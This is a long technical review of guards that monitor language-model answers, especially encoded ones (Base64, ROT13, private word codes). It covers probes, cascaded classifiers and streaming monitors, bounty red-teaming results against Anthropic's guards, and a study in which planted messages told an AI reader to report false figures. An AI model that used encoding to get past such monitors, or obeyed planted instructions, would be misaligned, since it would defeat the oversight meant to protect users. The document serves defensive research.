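For an encoded answer, this training lets the probe keep its score low through a plain introduction and raise it when the encoded text begins. Whether the score does rise depends on the training examples and their labels. The labels were scores from a larger classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. If that classifier misread a cipher, the probe would be trained on a wrong label. Labels taken directly from the synthetic data led to similar performance overall. They might be more reliable for ciphers, because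 the intended content of each example is known before it is encoded.

The probe adds little computation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, it needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

### Sending doubtful exchanges to a larger classifier

The final system combines the probe with an exchange classifier in a cascade, in which a cheap test decides when to run an expensive one. The probe scores every exchange during generation. If its score passes a threshold, an exchange classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange as well, and the system computes

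final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Suppose the probe gives a logit of 3 and the classifier gives −5. The final score is 0.55 × 3 + 0.45 × (−5) = −0.6, so with a cut-off of zero the answer would continue. Because the weights add up to 1, the final score always lies between the two logits, which avoids counting shared evidence twice.

Combining the scores helps because the two guards make different mistakes. On a set of about 7,000 exchanges from jailbreak attempts, the small external classifier's ranking of the exchanges was closer to another external classifier's than to the probe's. The pair also let fewer attacks through than either guard alone. A possible reason is that the probe reads the activations of the model writing the answer, while the external classifier has only the text. The researchers did not test separately whether combining the guards helps with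 ciphers. It might, since a model that writes a cipher correctly must represent something about its content, but the activations may not represent that content in a form that a linear probe can use.

The system ran on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, recording its verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%, or about one in 110 escalations. So many false alarms are acceptable because most of them use some extra computation but do not interrupt the user.

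The table gives the computing cost of each design, with the system of separate classifiers set at 100.

| Design | Relative cost |
|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 |
| One exchange classifier for all traffic | 150 |
| Small exchange classifier, with a larger one for about 10% of traffic | 27.8 |
| Probe, with an exchange classifier for about 5.5% of traffic | 3.5 |

The exchange classifier uses more compute than the separate pair because it reads the answers with a larger model. The compute reduction in the third row comes partly from the cascade, but the newer classifier and a more efficient pipeline account for a threefold reduction by themselves. In the last row, the external classifier uses nearly all of the remaining compute.

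This approach uses little compute because the exchange classifier runs only on exchanges that the probe scores highly. If the probe gives an encoded answer a low score, the exchange classifier never checks it, even if it could have interpreted the code. A developer could reduce this risk by also escalating answers that raise an obfuscation flag. If the flag added another 1% of traffic to the 5.5% already escalated, compute use would rise by about 18% but would remain far below what running the exchange classifier on everything would require.

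Cunningham and colleagues also had people try to break each system. Those who attacked the exchange classifier found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt than those who attacked the separate classifiers. The attackers were free to disguise answers, but the researchers don't report results for encoded answers separately.

### Labelling the token where harm begins

Other developers label individual tokens, so that a guard can learn where the harm begins. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming guard from Alibaba's Qwen Team with two classification heads, which are small output layers on top of a shared language model. One head classifies the user's request, and the other classifies each new token of the answer as safe, controversial or unsafe.

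The developers create the token labels from answers already labelled unsafe or controversial. They cut each answer after every token and have several language models continue the text. If another guard judges at least 85% of the completed answers unsafe or controversial, a large language model checks whether the text before the cut is already unsafe on its own. The first token that meets both conditions marks the onset of harm. That token and every later one receive the original answer's label.

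Kavumba and colleagues train their guard to give early warnings based on likely continuations. The Qwen Team's final check rules out such warnings because models may continue a harmless prefix in a harmful way. This choice matters more when the user requests an encoded answer. If the large model can't decode the prefix, it will probably never label the text unsafe, and the labelling process may find no onset.

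In use, the guard flags an answer only when it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial. If each token of a harmless 500-token answer had an independent 1% chance of a wrong label, at least one wrong label would be almost certain, but the chance of two in a row would be about 5%. Errors on neighbouring tokens are rarely independent, so the real benefit is smaller. Waiting for the second token delays a correct alarm by one token.

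The Qwen Team tested the guard's timing on 813 answers in which human annotators had marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence. In about 86% of cases, the first token the guard flagged fell within that sentence. On 569 samples that also included the model's reasoning, which is longer and less orderly, the guard detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 66.8% of cases. Its average accuracy score was only about two points below that of the version that reads complete answers. The guard supports 119 languages and dialects, and the team describes training and test data in many natural languages, but it reports no results on ciphers or invented languages.

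### Training on unfinished answers

Like Yu and colleagues, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Judgment to Interference* that guards trained on complete answers do worse on unfinished ones. To fix this, they built the Streaming Content Monitor and trained it on FineHarm, their data set of about 29,000 requests and answers with a label for every word. A language model first labelled the harmful sentences. The researchers then marked the nouns, verbs and other content words in those sentences as harmful, but not words such as "of" and "the".

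The monitor learns to score each token using the request and the answer so far. During training, an additional component scores the complete answer, and a logical rule links the two. If the whole answer is harmful, at least one of its tokens should be harmful. The loss for breaking this rule is

L(logic) = −log(1 − c + c · m)

where c is the harm probability for the complete answer and m is the highest probability for any token. If c is 0.9 and m is only 0.1, the loss is 1.66. If m rises to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.09. The rule therefore passes information about the complete answer to the token scores, and the researchers remove the additional component after training.

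The monitor stops an answer once it has marked k tokens as harmful, even if they are far apart. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased the share of alarms that were correct from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful answers detected from about 99% to 91%. Since the count never goes down, a long harmless answer has more chances to reach k than a short one.

The 7-billion-parameter monitor detected 97.2% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless ones. A guard of the same size, trained on complete answers but applied to partial answers as they grew, detected 98.4% and wrongly flagged 36.8%. Li and colleagues report that their monitor needed only the first 18% of an answer's tokens on average, and that it caught over 80% of harmful answers within the first 30%.

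Part of this speed may come from the request. Of the 12,837 harmful answers in FineHarm, all but 160 followed a harmful request. A classifier that gave every answer the same label as its request would be right about 79% of the time. The monitor is much more accurate than that, so it must also be using the answers, but the early stops don't show how much the first few words of an answer contributed.

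The main experiments don't separately test encoded answers. The labelling method would also be hard to apply to them, because nobody can pick out the nouns and verbs in a Base64 string without decoding it. A developer could label the plain text before encoding it, but would then have to match the encoded tokens to each word. This matching is easy for a letter shift but harder for Base64, where one character can carry parts of two letters.

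### Predicting what is likely to follow

The phrase "how to overdose" can set off a false alarm even in advice on preventing an overdose. *FreoStream* adds a second check for such cases to the smallest Qwen3Guard streaming model. When that model marks a token as unsafe, a copy with a small set of additional weights writes a short summary of what is likely to follow. The copy then reasons about the prefix and the predicted continuation together and classifies the answer. The system blocks the answer only if the second check also finds it unsafe.

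To train the second check, its developers gave GPT-4o unfinished answers and had it write the summaries and the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared each summary with the real continuation, and the developers discarded poor matches. The check runs while the basic guard continues to monitor the answer, which reduces the delay. But the check's reasoning can be up to 1,024 tokens long, so a product that must not show harmful text would still need to hold the answer back until the check finishes.

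The developers also use the reasoning examples to improve the basic guard. They calculate a gradient, the direction in which to change the guard's weights, for the reasoning task (gʳ) and for ordinary safety detection (gˢ). They keep only the part of gʳ that lies along gˢ and add it to gˢ:

g = gˢ + c · gˢ, with c = (gʳ · gˢ) / ‖gˢ‖²

This weights both parts equally, as the paper does, and leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The result is (1 + c)gˢ, a multiple of the ordinary safety gradient. The reasoning examples can therefore make each training step larger or smaller, or reverse it if c is below −1, but can't otherwise change its direction.

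The tests removed each of the two parts in turn, with GPT-4o as the protected model. The full system wrongly blocked an average of 7.20% of answers on four sets of sensitive but harmless requests, compared with 28.71% without the prediction step. Prediction did not help the system catch more attacks. Four jailbreak methods succeeded an average of 12.51% of the time with it and 12.03% without it. Removing the change to the basic guard's training raised attack success to 17.10% and left wrongful blocking almost unchanged.

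These results follow from the design, because the prediction step runs only after an alarm and can only cancel it. If the basic guard passes an encoded answer as safe, the prediction step never runs. *FreoStream* reports no separate results for encoded answers. To use this kind of prediction for them, a developer would have to trigger it from the request or an obfuscation flag, and train it to predict the form of the continuation as well as its content.

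## Does judging the answer in context beat judging it alone?

A guard needs the conversation to read an answer in a private code. It is unclear whether context helps with other encoded answers, because nobody appears to have tested the same guard on the same encoded answers with and without the request. The closest evidence comes from attacks on Anthropic's guards, where the exchange classifier did better than separate classifiers, but the difference could be due to chance. Several studies of ordinary text compare other combinations of request and answer.

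### Attacks on Anthropic's guards

Cunningham and colleagues offered rewards to people who found ways past their guards, a practice called red-teaming. The attackers looked for a single method to make the guarded model answer eight dangerous questions in detail. An answer counted if it covered at least half as many points on a marking scheme as the answer of a model without safeguards. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight questions, and universal if it worked on all of them.

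| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

Per query, attackers found 2.1 times as many high-risk vulnerabilities in the separate classifiers as in the single exchange classifier. But the comparison rests on only 15 vulnerabilities. Suppose that the two systems were equally hard to break and that every query had the same small, independent chance of success. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, so each vulnerability would have a 24.5% chance of being one of its own. On average it would have 3.7 of the 15. The chance that it would have two or fewer is

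P(0) + P(1) + P(2) = 0.015 + 0.071 + 0.163 = 0.249

where P(k) = C(15, k) × 0.245ᵏ × 0.755¹⁵⁻ᵏ. This is a one-sided exact test, which counts only results at least as favourable to the exchange classifier as the one observed. Two equally strong systems would produce such a result about one time in four.

The systems may still differ in strength, because the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.48 to 19. That range includes both a modest disadvantage and a large advantage for the exchange classifier. If the attackers had sent four times as many queries to each system and found vulnerabilities at the same rates, the probability would have been about 0.03.

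Treating queries as independent probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. An attacker can reuse one trick in several successful attacks, and a skilled attacker may account for many of the successes against one system. The researchers don't report how many people found the 15 vulnerabilities or how many distinct tricks they used. They also counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes. Because refusals depend on the guard being tested, this rule may have selected different kinds of users for the two systems.

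The results for universal attacks are similar. Attackers found four against the separate classifiers, after an average of 27 hours of work, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. That is 5.8 and 4.4 attacks per million queries, a small difference. The gap in hours is larger, but the 100 hours come from a single attack. If the time to find an attack followed the same exponential distribution for both systems, a single attack would take at least 3.7 times as long as the average of four others about 7% of the time. The attackers reported their own hours, and the averages exclude time spent by attackers who failed.

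The two later systems also use exchange classifiers. Together the three systems had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and the same test then gives about 0.045. This is reasonable evidence that Anthropic's guards improved, but it doesn't show that context was the cause, because the later systems also used newer classifiers and the last one added a probe. The researchers had also replaced four of the eight questions, given attackers sample questions with their marking schemes, and moved rewards towards universal attacks. Some of these changes should have helped attackers, while the new rewards may have discouraged them from submitting attacks that worked on only six or seven questions.

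Results from the later systems also do not confirm that context makes attacks much slower to find. High-risk vulnerabilities took an average of 33 hours to find in the second exchange-based system, and the only one found in the last system took 30 hours. Expert attackers working outside the reward programme also found universal attacks on the second system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

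### Other differences between the two systems

Even a clear gap between the first two systems could have several causes. The exchange classifier has more context, but it also reads the answers with a larger model, which requires 50% more compute. Cunningham and colleagues don't report a version of the older system with an equally large output classifier, so the larger model could account for some or all of the gain.

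The attackers also faced different models, Claude Opus 4 with the exchange classifier and Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the separate classifiers. The researchers don't believe this affects the comparison substantially, because earlier work at Anthropic found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. This reasonably addresses the concern that one model might refuse more requests than the other.

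It is a weaker reply to the concern that the models might differ in how well they write disguised answers. An answer counts as a success only if it gets past the guard and is still detailed, and disguise can make answers worse. In the same paper, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack that scattered the request and disguised the answer, and to 49% under another. If Opus 4 writes better in disguise than Sonnet 3.7, attackers of the exchange classifier had an easier task, and the comparison understates the guard's advantage. The researchers didn't run the same test on Sonnet 3.7, so the size and direction of this effect are unknown.

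The comparison does control for false alarms on ordinary conversations, because the researchers set both systems to refuse 0.1% of the chats in WildChat. In the first week of real use, the exchange classifier refused 0.038% of traffic and the separate classifiers refused 0.073%. So the exchange classifier didn't have fewer vulnerabilities just because it blocked more.

A larger obstacle is that the older system's input classifier also read the request. The comparison is therefore between judging the request and answer together and judging them separately, and it doesn't measure how well a guard would do without the request. The published counts aren't split by type of encoding, but Anthropic could learn more from its existing records by sorting the 15 vulnerabilities by whether a reader needs the request to understand the answer. If context explains the difference, the separate classifiers'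 extra vulnerabilities should mostly involve private codes.

### Adding the answer to the request

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, kept the guard fixed and varied its input. They sent about 6,000 prompts to seven openly available models and kept 41,944 prompt-answer pairs. A language model labelled a pair harmful if the answer complied with a malicious request. The researchers checked 1,050 labels with two human annotators, and the model and both annotators agreed on 90% of them.

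Only 3.66% of the pairs were harmful, although about half of the prompts were labeled "malicious" in their original data sets. Of the 509 prompts that led at least one model to write something harmful, only 18 did so with all seven models, so a guard that reads only the request can't predict which models will comply.

The researchers trained five guards on prompts with complete answers, then tested each guard with and without the answer. Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which shows how precision changes as the threshold falls and the guard catches a larger share of the harmful pairs (its recall). A perfect guard scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.036 here, the share of pairs that are harmful.

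| Guard | Request only | Request and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 |

Every guard did better with the answer. Llama Guard 3 improved most, but partly because of how the test was set up. All five guards were trained on examples that included an answer, then had to judge requests without one. Llama Guard 3 seems to have handled the missing answer badly, since the other guards scored between 0.379 and 0.510 on the same requests. Mishra and colleagues note that a guard trained only on requests might have done better, but they didn't train one.

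They also tested the guards on growing, fixed portions of finished answers. With the first 30%, the guards reached about 85% to 95% of their score on complete answers, and four of the five had made most of their improvement by 10%. A live monitor can't use these percentages directly, because an answer's final length is unknown until it ends. The researchers didn't measure how much harmful text a working monitor would let through.

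The early gain probably comes largely from learning whether the model has refused. An answer that opens with an apology is usually safe, while one that opens with "Sure! Here is how" may not be. This explanation is worth checking because *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) finds that, at the same false alarm rate, monitors that read harm from the model's activations have no advantage over the model's own tendency to refuse.

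A similar cue may exist for encoded answers. If a user asks for an answer in cipher and the model replies with a plain apology, the guard can read the refusal. If the model replies in ciphertext, it has probably complied, even if the guard can't read the text. That may be enough to justify stopping the answer when the request is clearly harmful, but it is weak evidence of harm when the request is harmless or in a private code.

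Mishra and colleagues measured how much it helps a guard to read the answer as well as the request. A developer whose guard already reads the answer needs to know how much adding the request would help. The experiment can't show this, because none of the guards read the answer without the request. It also did not test encoded answers.

### Taking the request away

Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, tested Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety filter on 1,250 conversations that human annotators had labelled. The filter checked the request alone, the answer alone, or both separately, and blocked the answer if any check raised a flag.

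| What the filter checked | Useful answers shown | Harmful answers shown |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.0% | 3.68% |
| Request only | 47.84% | 1.28% |
| Answer only | 85.68% | 2.40% |
| Request and answer, separately | 45.84% | 0.96% |

Checking the request as well as the answer cut the number of harmful answers shown from 30 to 12, but it also blocked nearly half of the useful ones. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models were already handling most harmful requests safely, so a filter on the request blocked many answers that would have been fine. The benchmark contains far more harmful material than normal traffic, but the ranking was the same on 5,654 public prompts with a different filter.

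An exchange classifier is meant to avoid this trade-off by using the request to interpret the answer. Hu and colleagues didn't include one, and because they kept the filter's severity threshold the same in every arrangement, the false positive rates differed too. We therefore can't tell from their results whether reading the request and answer together would have saved most of the useful answers.

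Research on conversations between people shows that classifiers can struggle to benefit from context. *Calling the Bluff* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which context changed 38.3% of human judgements about whether a message was harmful. In another study, a detector caught 60.1% of abusive messages aimed at someone's identity in general, but only 25.3% when the abuse depended on what came before. The paper also cites a 2020 study by Pavlopoulos and colleagues that found no gain in toxicity detection from adding context. People evidently use context to judge a message, but a classifier given the same context won't necessarily learn to use it.

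Extra text can even make a guard worse, at least when the text is retrieved documents rather than a user's instructions. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025) studies systems that search for documents and add them to the prompt. Adding these documents changed guards' verdicts on answers in 8.4% of cases on average. The researchers examined 150 of the changed verdicts, and in 64% of them the guard missed harmful content that it had caught without the documents. Earlier, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) hid the answer to test whether guards' verdicts on answers really depended on the prompt.

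No published study appears to remove the request from a single guard and measure the effect on encoded answers.

### Why the type of encoding matters

The expected benefit of context is very different for public and private encodings, so a single average over both could be misleading.

A guard can recognise and decode a Base64 answer without seeing the request, so knowing the request could save a few tokens at most. A letter shift takes a little longer to recognise, so the request could save more time there. Some evidence also suggests that a decoder alone can restore much of the detection lost to encoding. Zhang and colleagues' DecipherGuard does this for encoded prompts, which it decodes before a guard classifies them. The same approach should work on answers in a public encoding, although a guard without a decoder might still need the request to interpret the answer.

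Any output-only classifier is limited in judging answers written in a private code because it lacks the key. Suppose two users have each taught the model a word list, and "mivo" means "soup" in the first list and "garden" in the second. Both users then receive "Ka mivo len dastu". As a harmless test, suppose the guard's only rule is to block any mention of soup. The guard should block the first answer and allow the second, though their text is identical.

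An output-only classifier receives the same four words both times, so it must flag both or neither. Over many such pairs,

detection rate = false positive rate

whatever the threshold. If the developer allows 1% false positives, the classifier catches 1% of the forbidden answers. A bigger model or more training can't change this. An exchange classifier could in principle get every pair right, although nothing guarantees that it will learn to use the word lists.

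Yu, Jiang and colleagues apply the same idea to ordinary conversations, using pairs of dialogues that end in the same message but differ in what came before. One of their measures is pairwise correctness, the share of pairs in which the detector judges both dialogues correctly. A detector that reads only the last message scores zero on pairs whose two dialogues have different correct verdicts.

Scrambled alphabets fall between these extremes, because a capable code-breaker could decode the answer without the conversation once there is enough text. Context should therefore help most in the first sentence and less as the answer gets longer.

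### A cleaner experiment

A better test would run the same saved exchanges through the same type of classifier and change only what the classifier can read.

| The classifier reads | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | The starting point |
| The answer and an unrelated request | Whether extra text alone changes the verdict |
| The answer and the name of the encoding or its key | How much context helps the classifier read the answer |
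| The answer and the whole conversation | The full effect, including what the request suggests about the user's aims |
| The request alone | How often the classifier could reach its verdict without the answer |

The third version resembles how Sharma and colleagues graded disguised answers. One language model read the request and wrote instructions for decoding the answer, and a second model followed them without seeing the request. In their prompt, the researchers describe the decoding instructions as especially important for random substitutions, where the second model needs the mapping. If a guard did as well with the key as with the whole conversation, a developer could give an output-only classifier the key without the rest of the request.

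Each version needs its own training. The results for Llama Guard 3 suggest that a classifier trained on both texts may do badly when one is missing, even if it doesn't need that text. The developer should start each version from the same base model, use the same examples, and remove the relevant text during both training and testing. Alternatively, the developer could train one classifier and hide the request in a random half of the examples, so that it learns to judge answers with and without the request.

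The exchanges should include plain text, Base64, a letter shift, a scrambled alphabet, an invented vocabulary and a code made of ordinary words. Each form needs both harmful and harmless messages, on matching topics and of similar length. Zhang and colleagues show how to check whether a guard's result depends on prompt length. They count the prompts the guard blocked, then block the same number of the longest or shortest prompts. If the guard separates harmful from harmless prompts no better than this simple rule, its result could come from length alone.

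It would also help to record whether the classifier has decoded the message. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), a test of disguised Chinese characters, pairs each disguised text with its original, and models must return both the recovered message and a safety verdict. Only some of its prompts include a warning about the disguise. If the classifier returns only a score, the developer could train a copy to write out the decoded message.

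All versions must have the same false positive rate, or the one that blocks the most exchanges will appear to detect the most harmful ones. The developer should adjust each version's threshold until it flags, say, 1% of harmless exchanges in each form. An average over all forms could hide the fact that a classifier blocks every harmless exchange in cipher and almost none in plain text. With 1,000 harmless exchanges per form, a rate of 1% means about 10 false alarms and has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. Because one alarm ends a streamed answer, an exchange should count as flagged if the classifier raises an alarm at any point.

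The main result should be how much harmful text reaches the user. Tokens are a poor unit for comparing forms, because a token of Base64 carries less of the message than a token of English. Measuring the decoded message avoids this:

exposure = harmful characters shown before the stop / all harmful characters in the answers

The calculation must include answers that the guard never stops. Otherwise, a guard that caught only the easiest answers could appear to be the fastest. Suppose four answers each contain 100 harmful characters after decoding, and the guard stops three of them after 0, 10 and 20 characters but misses the fourth. The average delay among the stopped answers is 10 characters, but 130 of the 400 harmful characters get through, an exposure of 32.5%.

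Using the same exchanges for both versions also makes the comparison more precise. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) had to adjust its comparison of two models statistically because they had answered different prompts. With saved exchanges, the developer can use McNemar's test, which Hu and colleagues apply to their filters and which counts only the cases where the two versions reach different results. Suppose the full conversation let a guard catch 30 harmful answers that it missed without context, but made it miss 12 that it had caught. Two equally good versions would differ by that much or more only about 0.8% of the time.

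Saved attacks are a biased test because the attackers chose them to beat a particular guard. A collection built against an output-only classifier will make that classifier look weak and the exchange classifier look strong. The developer could reduce this bias by collecting equal numbers of attacks against each version. Live red-teaming would still be necessary, because attackers change their methods once they know that the guard reads the request. Randomly assigning attackers to guards that protect the same model would remove most of the differences that make Anthropic's comparison hard to interpret.

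## When does the conversation mislead the monitor?

A monitor that reads the request can give it too much weight. It may block a harmless answer because the request sounded dangerous, or pass a harmful answer because the request sounded innocent. Encoding makes both mistakes more likely, since a monitor that can't read the answer must rely mostly on the request.

### A guard that judged the prompt

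In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026) measured how much a guard relied on the prompt shortcut of judging the request alone. HaloGuard 2.0 is a streaming guard with 0.8 billion parameters. It reads the prompt and gives each token of the answer a probability of being unsafe. The researchers work for Astroware AI, which developed the guard, and no outside group appears to have repeated their tests.

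They generated 332 pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same prompt. In each pair, one answer turns harmful partway through and the other stays safe. The table gives the results for the first version of the guard, with counts worked out from the published percentages.

| Answers the guard flagged | Share of pairs | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the harmful one (correct) | 13.9% | 46 |
| Both | 45.8% | 152 |
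| Neither | 40.4% | 134 |
| Only the safe one | 0% | 0 |

In 286 of the 332 pairs, the guard gave both answers the same verdict. It must have made some use of the answers, because a guard that ignored them would have no correct pairs. But it never got a pair backwards (last row), and Lenin and colleagues argue that this shows it was judging the prompt, since a guard that read the answers would sometimes make that mistake. Their argument is weak, because a perfect guard would never get a pair backwards either.

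The timing of the alarms is better evidence. On the harmful answers, the guard's median first alarm came 40 tokens before the harmful text began. A later version, tested on public benchmarks, raised 37.4% of its false alarms within the first three tokens of the answer. Its average score at the first token was 0.59 on safe answers it went on to flag and 0.24 on safe answers it passed. One token contains almost no information about the answer, so most of the difference must come from the prompt.

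### How the training data taught the shortcut

The first version was trained on 478,532 answers, of which 144,721 were unsafe. In 97.8% of the unsafe answers, the harm began at the first token, because the models that wrote them tended to comply immediately.

The guard therefore had to label the first token of these answers "unsafe", though that token might be only "Sure" or "The". The prompt was the best evidence available at that point, and training rewarded the guard for using it. Training did little to teach the guard what a change from safe to harmful text looks like, because only 3,122 of its examples contained one.

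The paired test was unusually hard for the first version because every harmful answer in it turned harmful partway through. Only about 1 in 46 unsafe answers in training did so. The 13.9% therefore does not estimate how often the guard is right on ordinary traffic.

Llama Guard also relies on the prompt, though less than WildGuard and Qwen3Guard do. In Lek and colleagues' matched-prompt test, attaching the same safe answer to an unsafe prompt raised the rate of "unsafe" verdicts by 20.8 percentage points for Llama Guard 3 and 13.2 for Llama Guard 4.

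Single words can also mislead a guard. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito", WildGuard was right 77% of the time and a small version of IBM's Granite Guardian 28%. In another test, which used harmless prompts containing words typical of attempts to hijack a model, a Granite guard's false positive rate rose from 1.8% with one such word to 10.6% with three. "Cipher", "decode" and "hidden message" could have the same effect if they appeared mainly in attacks in a guard's training data.

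### Paired answers and exact onsets

Lenin and colleagues repaired the guard with 106,043 new answers, about half of them unsafe. They paired each safe answer with an unsafe one that responded to the same prompt in similar words and at a similar length. The guard could therefore tell the two apart only from the answers themselves.

In the first of two earlier attempts, the researchers relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding unsafe twins. This halved the false positive rate, but the guard began to treat whole topics as safe and caught 17 percentage points fewer harmful answers. In the second attempt, a different model wrote each twin in a pair. The guard's score on the test pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its average F1 on public benchmarks improved by only 0.16 points. The guard had probably learned to tell the two models' writing styles apart. In the final data, the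 same model wrote both twins.

The new answers also gave the guard the exact point where harm began. Of the unsafe answers, 51.2% began with a safe opening. The researchers generated the opening and the harmful continuation separately, so they knew where the onset of harm was. Every token before the onset had the label "safe", and the rest had the label "unsafe". In answers that changed partway through, errors within 16 tokens of the onset counted three times as much as other errors.

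They then trained a copy of the first guard on the new data and averaged the weights of the two models:

released guard = ½ × first guard + ½ × corrected guard

Average F1 over six English benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912. The largest gains in F1, 17.4 and 13.0 points, were on the two benchmarks made up mostly of safe answers to harmful-sounding prompts. We would expect this pattern if the guard relied less on the prompt.

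But the benchmarks were not fully independent of the repair. The researchers chose the guard's thresholds on these benchmarks, though choosing them on one half and testing on the other still gave 83.3. They also used the first guard's mistakes on the benchmarks to decide what kinds of new answers to write. They removed copies and near-copies of the test items from the new data, but it still targeted the weaknesses the benchmarks had exposed.

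Lenin and colleagues don't report the released guard's score on the 332 pairs (the 88% is from the early attempt with mismatched twins), so it is unclear how much of the shortcut remains. The released guard is an equal average of the two models. The closest available figure is from an earlier round of the repair, when an equal average had an "onset recall" of 47.6% on the same answers, compared with 72.6% for the corrected model alone. Averaging therefore undid part of the repair, though it raised F1 on the benchmarks from 76.3 to 81.0.

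### Hiding the request from the guard

A simpler way to prevent the shortcut is to withhold the prompt. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), a language model labels each answer as compliance, refusal or another type without reading the prompt, so that the labels depend on the answer itself. This method has a serious drawback for encoded output, because without the prompt the guard doesn't have the key to any private code.

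A developer can instead show the guard the prompt but ask only about the answer. The template in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* includes the user's message but limits the verdict to the last reply. This approach can probably work, since the two guards with separate templates did well in Lek and colleagues' test, though their training also differed from that of the other guards.

### The same shortcut with ciphers

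A guard trained mostly on harmful cipher exchanges may learn to block every request for a cipher. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 cipher requests in its training set lead to harmful answers. A guard that blocks all 1,000 is right 95% of the time without decoding anything. If only 10 in 1,000 cipher requests lead to harmful answers in real use, the same guard is wrong 99% of the time.

Researchers can overlook this if their test set also lacks harmless ciphers, as Youstra and colleagues' did. Astroware's weekly attack programme includes a category in which the model writes encoded harmful content, but Lenin and colleagues give no results for it.

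Paired answers should help with ciphers too, provided the answers in each pair differ in meaning but not in form. As a harmless test, suppose again that the guard's only rule is to block any mention of soup, and that the user has asked for answers with each letter shifted by three places.

| Allowed answer | Forbidden answer | What the guard can learn |
|---|---|---|
| An apology in English | Wkh vrxs lv krw ("The soup is hot") | To block ciphertext |
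| Wkh euhdg lv krw ("The bread is hot") | Wkh vrxs lv krw ("The soup is hot") | To recognise the word that differs |

The pair in the first row occurs whenever a model refuses harmful requests in plain English and fulfils them in cipher. A developer who collected real answers without checking whether they were in plain English or cipher could therefore teach the guard to block ciphertext. Even with the second pair, the guard could memorise "vrxs" instead of learning the cipher, so the training data should vary the cipher's shift.

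The request also has to allow correct answers with different content, as "Answer my cooking questions in base64" does. "Write 'The soup is hot' in base64" has only one correct answer.

If the developer knows where harm begins in the plain text, they can also locate exactly where it begins in the encoded answer. A letter shift leaves every character in its place. In Base64, no encoded character mixes safe and harmful text if the safe opening's length is a multiple of three characters.

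The guard can also make the opposite error. If most harmless examples in training mention a puzzle or a treasure hunt, the guard may learn to treat a cipher as safe when these words appear. An attacker can easily add the same words to a harmful request.

### A filter that stopped ROT13

In *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?*, Guey, Jahangir and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI assistants tell their users about messages addressed to other AI systems, and happened to find a filter that reacted to a cipher. Assistants had to look up a fact, such as the number of items in stock, on a simulated notice board and return a reference code. In most sessions the board also carried a message to another AI, and the code appeared only inside that message.

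Half of these messages were in plain text and half were in ROT13, which shifts each letter thirteen places and turns "The soup is hot" into "Gur fbhc vf ubg". Half of each kind were harmless, and the rest told the reader to do something wrong, such as report a false item count. The main study covered four models, with 512 plaintext sessions and 512 ROT13 sessions.

A provider's filter stopped 87 sessions. All of them were among the 128 ROT13 sessions run on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

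| Claude Sonnet 4.6 sessions | Harmless message | Harmful message |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 0 of 64 stopped | 0 of 64 stopped |
| ROT13 | 42 of 64 stopped (66%) | 45 of 64 stopped (70%) |

Seven more Claude sessions, recorded as connection errors, had explicit filter notices in the raw data. Counting them would bring the total to 94 of 128.

The filter's decisions depended strongly on the form of the message and hardly, if at all, on its content. The two ROT13 rates differ by 4.7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 8 points if the sessions were independent. The harmful messages also passed every time in plain text, so the filter can't have stopped the encoded ones for their content. Two-thirds of the harmless ROT13 sessions ended without an answer, although the user had asked only for a fact and a code.

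The filter's workings are not public, and Guey and colleagues didn't observe what triggered it. It could have reacted to the ciphertext itself, to the model's attempt to decode it, or to something in the model's reply. The researchers reached the model through Amazon's cloud service, so it is also unclear which company's filter it was. It may have been a classifier trained to block coded communication, like those Sharma and colleagues describe, but nothing in the data confirms this.

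In the study, the ROT13 text was in a page that the model opened. The user hadn't written any ROT13, and nobody had asked the model to write it. A monitor that treats everything in the conversation as the user's request would hold the user responsible for a stranger's text, so it should record who wrote each part.

### Harmless reasons for an encoded answer

People have many ordinary reasons to ask for text in a code.

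| Use | Example |
|---|---|
| Puzzles and games | A clue for a treasure hunt in a letter shift |
| Programming | A Base64 string for testing a program |
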